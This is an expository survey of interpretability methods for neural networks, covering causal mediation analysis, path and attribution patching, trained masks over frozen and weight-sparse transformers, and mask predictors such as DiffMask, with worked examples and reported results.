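Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues did much to popularise this approach for language models with their 2020 paper *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt the ratio was about 0.14, and replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

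They built 2,873 prompts from 17 templates and 169 professions, and ran them on five versions of GPT-2. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention heads, they used a different kind of sentence, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" and replaced each head's attention weights with those from the changed sentence.

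Replacing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as replacing all of them, and most of the ten were in the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect and so cancel part of what the ten contribute. Replacing 4% of the neurons matched the effect of replacing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer after them, at the position of the profession. This is partly a result of the experiment's design, since replacing every embedding value at that position is the same as replacing the word.

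For the most important heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a non-linear network. In a longer version of the study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), they also compared the sum of the heads' separate effects with the effect of replacing all the heads at once. The two differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%, so testing one head at a time was fairly accurate for this behaviour.

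### Following a single path

Patching a head changes the input to every later part of the network that receives its output, so the result doesn't show which of those parts matters. To find out, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only where one chosen later part receives it and keeps the other heads at their original values.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They explain it with a network of two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, which each add their output to a running sum:

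output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each route through the network. Giving each appearance its own number makes it possible to change one without the others:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the route that passes through both layers, the researcher replaces *x₃* with the altered input and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary patching of *f₀* would also change *x₁*. Each additional layer doubles the number of routes, so a network with twelve such layers has 4,096 routes.

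Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a strong direct effect in favour of the right name. (A direct effect here is one that doesn't pass through other heads. Vig and colleagues used the term for the part of the input's effect that bypasses the component under study.) These heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They then found four earlier heads that make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. These four rely on heads that detect the repetition.

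The complete circuit has 26 heads. In the full model, the right name scores 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average. Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average leaves 87% of that gap.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the other name instead, so the extra length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

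Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an existing explanation. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model tends to continue with "athan", because it has seen that sequence before. According to the standard account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and an "induction head" in a later layer uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. They tested this on a two-layer model with 100,000 texts, feeding random other texts into every path to the induction heads that the account treats as unimportant. They scored the account by how much of the induction heads' effect survived:

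proportion explained = 1 − (average error of the account / average error if the induction heads didn't matter)

The standard account explained only 28%. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the figure to 49%. The measure is strict because it averages the absolute error on every token, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Even so, a mechanism that researchers had described as two cooperating heads involved a good deal more of the network.

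### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching applies the gradient approximation to all of them together:

estimated change in m = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

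Here *a* and *a′* are the activation's values on the original and altered inputs, and the last term is the slope. If the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated change is −0.8. Two ordinary runs give the activations, and one backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives all the slopes.

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why this method misses important parts. One is that the gradient can be almost zero at the starting point even though a large change would have a large effect. For instance, the share of attention that a head gives to one of two words follows an S-shaped curve. If the underlying score falls from 8 to −2, the share drops from nearly 1 to 0.12, but the curve is so flat at 8 that the estimate from the gradient is a drop of only 0.003.

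The other reason is that effects through different routes can cancel. Suppose a part raises the output by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.9 through another, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate for the second route is 10% too large, the estimated total effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with flat slopes, they recalculate the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it, which takes less than two extra runs. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at each layer in turn, which takes one backward pass per layer. They recommend using the estimates only to decide which parts to patch first, then patching the top candidates to rule out those whose estimates were too high. To look for parts whose estimates were too low, they patch random groups of the remaining parts and check whether any group has a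 large effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that the estimates can be far off, and proposed adding the next term of the Taylor series, which takes the curvature into account:

estimated change in m = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where *δ* is the change in the activation, *g* is the gradient and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The extra term costs one more backward pass for each part. For large changes they divide *δ* into five steps and apply the formula to each. The table gives the average error on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

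| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the first two tasks but hardly helps with recalling facts, where the error stays at around half the range. Zhang and Wang altered the input in the fact task by replacing a word with a random one, but this can't fully explain the remaining error, since they did the same in the number task. On the name task in Pythia-410M, a smaller model, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while the five-step version lowered it to 18%.

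Errors this large can change which parts of the network a researcher notices. One head in GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but it ranked 27th by gradient, so a researcher who patched only the top twenty candidates would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

To detect such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate. They treat a high ratio as a warning and recommend correcting only the parts that have one. But calculating the ratio already requires the curvature term, so this seems to save work only with the five-step version, which takes more computation.

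Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to the function immediately after the patched value. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. They conclude that local fixes, such as the one by Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete. But they didn't include that method in their comparison, and its local correction applies to attention rather than neurons, so such fixes may work better than this argument suggests.

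### Causes that single replacements miss

An exact patch can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5% because other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the most influence after the change and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, these heads don't normally move the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero and so favors networks that can do without any particular part.

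A circuit can reproduce the model's output and still be incomplete, as the backup heads show. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer, came even closer to the full model's average gap than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, so the circuit evidently leaves out something the model can use. That difference is nearly as large as the original gap of 3.56.

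Mueller places such cases in a wider argument about counterfactual tests. Philosophers speak of overdetermination when either of two causes would be enough, so that removing just one changes nothing, as with the redundant words and neurons described earlier. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, it is a case of preemption. The backup heads are like Billy's rock in this second case, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not.

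Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the parts already found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did, though each round requires another complete search. With overdetermination, no single part has a visible effect, so the researcher doesn't know what to remove first. When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant parts usually each add a little to the output, in which case patching can detect them. Vig and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect. But researchers often keep only parts whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a redundant part's effect may be too small to meet it. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will miss those kinds more often.

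There are again far too many combinations to test, so Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It adds the most useful head to the set, then the head that helps most in combination with the first, and so on. Choosing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small this way takes only 1,395 evaluations. However, a greedy search that removes heads instead of adding them will also tend to overlook two fully redundant heads, because removing the first of them makes no difference.

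Patching in both directions takes less compute, only twice that of a single search. Suppose either of two heads is enough to make the model output "are". Putting the singular value of one head into the plural sentence does nothing, because the other head still has its plural value. Putting the plural value of one head into the singular sentence changes the answer to "are", which shows that the head matters. If both heads are needed, only the replacement in the plural sentence has an effect. Mueller recommends running both tests and keeping any part that has an effect in either one.

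His other objection concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose neuron A raises neurons B and C by 2 each, B adds its value to the output, and C subtracts its value from the output. Patching A then has no effect on the output, even though A affects B and B affects the output.

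A does affect the end of the chain if everything it contributes has to pass through B and it can set B to any of B's values. Mueller thinks this is rare for single neurons or heads, because information can take many other routes. The full residual stream at a given layer is such a bottleneck, but it contains too much to interpret easily. An arrow in a circuit diagram therefore normally describes only the two parts it connects.

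If researchers keep only the parts that affect the output, they can lose the steps by which a network builds up an important intermediate result. Mueller illustrates this with a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which an earlier study found in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained where this feature came from. He repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead of the model's output. This revealed features that detect individual numbers, then features for lists of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences.

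The drawback is that the circuit is larger and harder to read. The same search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the sample texts contain many citations. Mueller recommends running the search on more varied texts and testing the resulting circuit on texts that differ from them in controlled ways.

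## Training a mask over a frozen network

Greedy search tests one head after another, so its cost climbs quickly with the number of parts. Training a mask avoids this by adjusting the mask values of all parts together, using the same gradient descent that trains a network's weights. The objective introduced earlier, which adds up the mask values, is one case of a more general form:

loss(m) = task loss(x; w, m) + λ · penalty(m)

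Here *w* stands for the frozen weights and *m* for the list of mask values. At each step, the optimiser runs the masked network on a batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change with each mask value, and moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Masked parts need a baseline value, just as ablated ones do. If *a* is an activation and *b* its baseline, the masked activation is

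a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · b

With a baseline of zero, this is plain multiplication by *m*.

The task loss can measure either how often the masked network gives the right answer or how closely its output matches that of the intact network. Matching the intact network is usually better for explaining the network, because a mask trained on right answers can improve the score by removing whatever causes the network's mistakes.

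### Masks over neurons, heads, connections and weights

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, write the masked output of a transformer block as a weighted sum:

output = m₁f₁(x) + m₂f₂(x) + … + mₖfₖ(x)

Each *f* is the contribution of one head in an attention block or one neuron in a feed-forward block. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. A mask over heads is therefore quick to train and easy to read, but it can't show which part of a head's computation is necessary for the task.

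A mask can also cover connections, so that it changes only what one part of the network passes to another, as path patching does. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treat the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem over these connections. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting connections to feed-forward blocks.

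The finest masks cover single weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that neurons can be too coarse a unit, because two functions may send their results through the same neuron while using entirely different weights to compute them. A mask over weights would separate these functions, which would overlap in a mask over neurons. The disadvantage is the number of values to train, about 124 million for GPT-2 small.

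### What the penalty does to the values

Suppose the task loss depends on one part's mask value as a(1 − m)²/2, where *a* is now a constant that measures how much the task needs the part. The loss is zero when the part is intact and a/2 when it is gone. An L1 penalty adds λ|m| and an L2 penalty adds λm²/2. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives the best mask value in each case:

L1: −a(1 − m) + λ = 0, so m = max(0, 1 − λ/a)

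L2: −a(1 − m) + λm = 0, so m = a/(a + λ)

An L0 penalty adds a flat charge of λ whenever *m* is not zero. Since a kept part costs the same at any value, its best value is 1, and it is worth keeping only if λ is less than a/2. With λ = 0.2, an important part and a minor one come out as follows:

| Penalty | Important part (a = 1) | Minor part (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
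| L0 | 1 | 0 |

L1 removes the minor part but also reduces the important one by a fifth. L2 reduces both but removes neither completely, so it doesn't select a subset. L0 removes the minor part and leaves the important one unchanged, because it penalises every nonzero value equally, regardless of size. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) prefer it for this reason in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*.

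In this example, a higher mask value under L1 or L2 does mean a more important part. One can also calculate *a* from the mask, and for any part that survives L1 it is λ/(1 − m). Both results require that each part affects the loss independently and with the same shape of curve, and that training has converged. Under those conditions, ablating the parts one by one would give the same ranking with much less work.

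A neuron's mask value is a poor measure of its importance when another neuron can do the same job. If either of two neurons is enough for the task, the loss might be (1 − m₁ − m₂)²/2 when their mask values sum to less than 1, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2, an L2 penalty gives each neuron 0.45, although a single neuron doing the same job would get 0.83. An L1 penalty fixes only the sum, at 0.80, so training may end with 0.4 and 0.4 or with 0.8 and 0. An L0 penalty keeps one neuron and drops the other, and which one it keeps is an accident of training.

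A fractional value also leaves the part running at reduced strength, which can change what the network computes. If a later neuron computes max(0, h − 1) and normally receives h = 2, its output is 1. A mask value of 0.5 halves the input and reduces the output to 0, the same as removing the input entirely. Elsewhere in a network, rescaling could improve the answer instead. Csordás and colleagues require binary masks because continuous ones might change the function they are trying to find.

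Huang and colleagues, by contrast, let mask values rise above 1 because this improves the masked model's performance. They want to make language models more efficient to run, so they can accept a change in what the model computes as long as it performs well. Letting values exceed 1 would be a poor choice for explaining the original model.

### Training values that end near zero or one

L0 has no useful gradient because the number of surviving parts stays the same as a mask value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, then drops by one when the value reaches zero. A common solution is to make the mask random during training. The optimiser then adjusts the probability that each part stays on, which changes smoothly, and the penalty becomes the expected number of parts in use.

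Louizos and colleagues introduced the Hard Concrete distribution for this purpose. With their usual settings, the training procedure draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 for each part and calculates

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β)

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The optimiser learns log α, and β is a constant. The trick is in the second line, which stretches the range of *s* slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cuts off the excess, so that many draws land exactly on 0 or 1. For example, with log α = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.2 gives m = 0, u = 0.3 gives 0.09 and u = 0.5 gives 0.5. About 23% of all draws give exactly 0 and another 23% exactly 1. The penalty for each part is the probability that its mask is not zero, which works out as σ(log α + 2.4β), or 0.77 in this case.

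Louizos and colleagues trained the gates and the weights together to make networks smaller and faster. When the network is frozen, only log α is trained. After training, the researcher removes the randomness and calculates one fixed gate value for each part, which may still be a fraction. Huang and colleagues object that this final mask can behave differently from the random masks used during training, and that the noise slows training.

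The Gumbel-sigmoid, which Csordás and colleagues use, draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ for each weight:

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

b = 1 if s > 0.5, otherwise 0

The network runs with the binary value *b*, which turns each weight fully on or fully off. The probability that *b* equals 1 is σ(l), where *l* is a learned number, regardless of the constant τ. Csordás and colleagues start every weight with a 0.9 probability of being on and lower this probability by penalising the sum of the *l* values. After training, they keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half.

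The threshold in the second line is flat everywhere except for one jump, so it passes no gradient back. The straight-through method ignores the threshold in the backward pass and uses the slope of *s* instead. Louizos and colleagues point out that this gives a biased gradient. Csordás and colleagues reply that the error cannot build up from layer to layer, because the gradient for any one mask value passes through only one such threshold.

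Some recent work trains masks without randomness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* passes one learned number per node through a step function and uses the derivative of a sigmoid in the backward pass. The OpenAI team also tried a Hard Concrete method for finding circuits but couldn't get it to work better than this one.

All these methods need a value for λ. If it is too low, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two tasks may seem to share far more weights than they do. If it is too high, the mask loses essential weights. Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the network's full task and raise λ until performance starts to fall. They then lower it slightly, for example to a level that keeps 95% of the original performance.

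### Specialisation and reuse in small networks

Csordás and colleagues used their masks to test whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a task requires the same function more than once. A programmer would do both by writing one routine for addition and another for multiplication, then calling each whenever necessary.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. Once a network was nearly perfect, they froze it and trained one mask on addition alone and another on multiplication alone. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

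With the addition mask, a feed-forward network scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication. It tended to add the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM with the wrong mask mostly produced numbers that were neither the sum nor the product, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

Csordás and colleagues also inverted the masks, removing the weights a mask had kept and keeping the rest. Without the weights for addition, the feed-forward network scored 69% on multiplication and 13% on addition. The LSTM failed at both, with 6% and 2%. The separation was therefore only partial, and they describe it as limited.

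To test reuse, they gave networks two pairs of numbers to add, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adding mechanism would have been enough for both. They trained a mask for each pair and then inverted it:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | those for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
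| LSTM | those for pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those for pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

Guessing would score 1%. The LSTM had evidently learned addition twice, in two nearly independent sets of weights. It did so even when it received the pairs one after the other and did not need to add them at the same time.

Because each pair has separate inputs and outputs, removing all the weights for pair 1 also cuts its numbers off from the rest of the network, which might be enough to explain this result. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with inverted masks only in the hidden layers, and kept the input and output weights that the full task needs. The LSTM still scored only 16% on pair 1, compared with 97% on pair 2.

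When they left the input and output layers unmasked, however, inverting the hidden-layer masks hardly mattered, and accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. The networks apparently had other ways to compute the answer that the masks had not identified, so "the weights for pair 1" are only one of the sets of weights that can handle that pair.

The same method gave similar results on larger problems. In one experiment, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, and the mask had removed nearly half of the LSTM's output weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues infer that the networks had learned separate patterns for particular combinations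 instead of a general rule. They are probably right, but the penalty on the mask favours whatever solution uses the fewest weights on its training examples. If a network had both a general rule and a smaller shortcut, the mask could keep the shortcut and remove the rule.

For image classifiers, they trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by nearly 100% in one with 110 layers. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the small network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

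Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks specialise to some degree but do not reuse mechanisms. Whether two tasks share weights depends mostly on whether they share inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on whether they need the same function. The researchers suggest that it is hard for a network to send data from different places to one mechanism, because the weights that move the data also transform it.

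### Masks over random networks

A high score under a mask doesn't prove that the network could do the task before it was masked. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks over untrained networks with random weights. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, while guessing would give 10% on either task. The researchers improved these results by giving all the weights in a layer the same size while keeping their random signs, and by scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. The best results were then 98.0% on digits and 76.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for normally trained networks.

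A mask can turn a frozen random network into a good classifier because there are so many possible masks. The digit network has about 266,000 weights and so 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ subsets, some of which happen to classify well. Zhou and colleagues call masking a form of training. Later, *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched a fully trained network with a mask over random weights, and *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) applied the idea to translation. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes the "strong lottery ticket conjecture", which holds that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork as good as a trained network with the same number of parameters.

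If a mask can create an adder out of random numbers, it might also have created the adders that Csordás and colleagues found. They tested this by masking only about half of a network's layers, either the early or the late ones. If the mask had created a new way of doing the task, the masked layers would produce signals that the unmasked layers could not use. In nearly all the networks, accuracy dropped only slightly. The exception was a very large feed-forward network on the double-addition task, with the early layers masked. A smaller version behaved like the other networks, so the cause may be that the large network combines several routes and the mask removed part of some of them.

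In another control, they checked that the method could find shared weights where these exist. They copied the input and output weights for one pair of numbers to the other pair, so that the hidden layers' input did not show which pair was in use. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. They also trained pairs of masks on the same image tasks with different random draws, and the masks in each pair overlapped by 93% on average.

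Trained networks should also generally cause less trouble. Csordás and colleagues trained each mask on part of what the network had already learned, so keeping the existing mechanism is usually the easiest way to reach a low loss. These controls are good evidence against the problem in the networks they studied, but they don't rule it out in every network, and it came back when researchers started to look for much smaller circuits.

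### Language models with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary language model, even a good mask tends to leave a circuit too large to understand. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* therefore makes the model sparse before masking it. The paper trains small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

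They then froze each model and trained masks for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. The masks covered neurons, attention channels (the separate numbers inside a head), and the points where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They set everything outside the mask to its average value over the training data. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well. Training masks also produced much smaller circuits than selecting the nodes with the highest gradient attribution.

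One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

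Removing only these few nodes from the full model badly damages its performance, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit.

The circuit for closing nested lists measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model really works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unmasked model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss under the mask, because it concerns the intact model.

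Another task, remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, shows why the team used averages instead of activation patching. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

The OpenAI team acknowledge that replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with their averages is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test, which replaces each of these nodes with any value it takes on real text, was much harder for their circuits to pass. Tuning the masks took 256 training runs for each combination of model and task, and some circuits needed further pruning by hand. The sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, which rules the method out for the largest models.

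### Small circuits that the model may not use

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a blog post by Drori (2026), repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases, and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But several tests suggested that the circuits didn't reflect what the models were doing.

The simplest test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the original task, a sentence begins with "when" and a name, and the model must continue it with the right pronoun, "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A good model of English would not make these predictions, yet masking produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring,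 but the nonsense result means that finding a 30-node circuit in these models is weak evidence of how they work.

Masking could also change what a node represents. One node responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the masked one. In a pronoun circuit, the mask had removed everything that directs a head's attention to the name, so the head attended to all words equally. The head still worked because it could pass on only values that respond to names. OpenAI's check for necessity would not detect such changes, since a node can be essential to both the full model and the circuit but play a different role in each.

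Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the training examples for the masks, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it must have been relying on something better than the second strategy. Drori trained 100 masks with different random starting points and kept the 77 that reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences because the masks had picked out the second strategy.

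This contrasts sharply with the 93% overlap that Csordás and colleagues found, though the two measures differ. They masked individual weights in image classifiers, and the circuits they found were much larger than the smallest possible. A search for the smallest circuit is more likely to find one that works by chance.

Part of the cause may be normalisation, which rescales the vector before the model converts it into scores. Removing most of the nodes makes the vector smaller, so normalisation magnifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can decide the answer. When Drori held the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. This fix is not enough, because the circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

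Drori replaced masked values with zero instead of the average because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. OpenAI's circuits may therefore be more reliable than Drori's. A commenter on Drori's post proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unwanted nodes during training, instead of all of them at once, so that a circuit would have to work regardless of which other nodes were present.

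Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search for circuits altogether. They set a single weight to zero, find the words in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to describe these places with a short piece of code. One weight, for instance, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then switch the weight off everywhere except where the description applies and measure how much of its effect returns:

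recovery = 1 − (L_f − L) / (L_off − L)

*L* is the normal loss, *L_off* is the loss without the weight, and *L_f* is the loss with the weight active only where the description applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A description passes if the recovery is at least 0.75, the recovery with the weight active only where the description does not apply is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half the text. To count as robust, it must also score reliably well on ten pieces of text that were not used to write or choose it.

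By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's had a robust description, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training seems to make single weights more meaningful across ordinary text, where a task-specific mask can't have produced the effect. But even in the best model, about 85% of the sampled nonzero weights had no short description that passed.

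### Masks on larger models

Training a mask takes moderate resources even for large models. Huang and colleagues trained masks over the heads and feed-forward neurons of models as large as Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Their best models lost only about 1% of performance on standard tests with 20% of the parts removed. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters, would need only tens of millions of mask values, and that training takes fewer than 30 million tokens of text. Because their masks preserve general ability, they identify parts a model can do without but don't explain how it does any particular task.

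The objective also works in reverse, to find parts whose removal destroys an ability. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used Hard Concrete masks to look for neurons behind memorised personal data, such as names in court documents. They trained the mask to make the model fail on the personal details but still predict other text, with a penalty on the number of neurons removed. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the memorised details of court cases fell from 63.3% to 20.0%, while accuracy on other memorised text fell from 80.0% to 74.7%.

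Removing about 3.5% of the neurons brought accuracy on personal details close to zero, but performance on other text began to decline once more than 2% were removed. The neurons that hold personal data are evidently used for other text as well. A mask that selects neurons to remove also handles redundancy better than one that selects a sufficient set, because the details remain available until every copy is removed.

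Most of these methods train a new mask from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single search policy, which found circuits for twelve behaviours and then for new ones without a fresh search for each.

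## Masks produced by a second network

A mask made of plain numbers is the same for every input. That works for attention heads, because the same heads can handle agreement in every sentence, but it doesn't work for words. A mask that keeps the second word of "The keys to the cabinet" would keep the wrong word in a sentence whose subject comes fifth. A researcher could fit a separate mask to each sentence, but each one would need a new optimisation. A mask predictor is a second network that outputs a mask for each input. It is trained once and then produces each new mask in a single pass.

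Like the hypernetworks of Ha and colleagues, a mask predictor produces settings for another network, but a mask is much smaller than a full set of weights. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, trained mask predictors for three frozen networks, one that classified photographs, one that judged film reviews and one that estimated how soluble a chemical is. On the reviews, the masks lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%. On the chemicals, they slightly reduced the network's error, from 0.846 to 0.831.

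The masks may have removed distracting parts of the chemical formulas, or the predictor, which had 20 layers, may have learned some chemistry and passed it on through the parts it kept. The difference could also be chance, since the dataset had only 1,128 compounds. Phillips and colleagues found that the masks usually highlighted atoms that chemists know to affect solubility. But a predictor that had learned chemistry would highlight the same atoms, so this finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

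### DiffMask and hindsight bias

De Cao and colleagues designed DiffMask to show which words a frozen language model needs for its answer. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the full text, and the researcher saves its hidden states up to a chosen layer.
2. At each of these layers, a classifier with a single hidden layer reads the states so far and votes on whether to keep each word. One vote against a word is enough to drop it.
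3. A learned baseline vector takes the place of each dropped word, and the model runs again.
4. Training adjusts the classifiers and the baseline to drop as many words as possible while the output stays close to the original.

The votes follow the Hard Concrete distribution, which lets gradients through. Instead of a fixed penalty on the number of words, the researcher sets a tolerance ε for the distance *D* between the original output *y* and the masked output *ŷ*:

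minimise the number of words kept, subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ ε

A multiplier on the distance enforces the limit. Training raises the multiplier when the outputs are too far apart and lowers it when they are closer than the limit requires.

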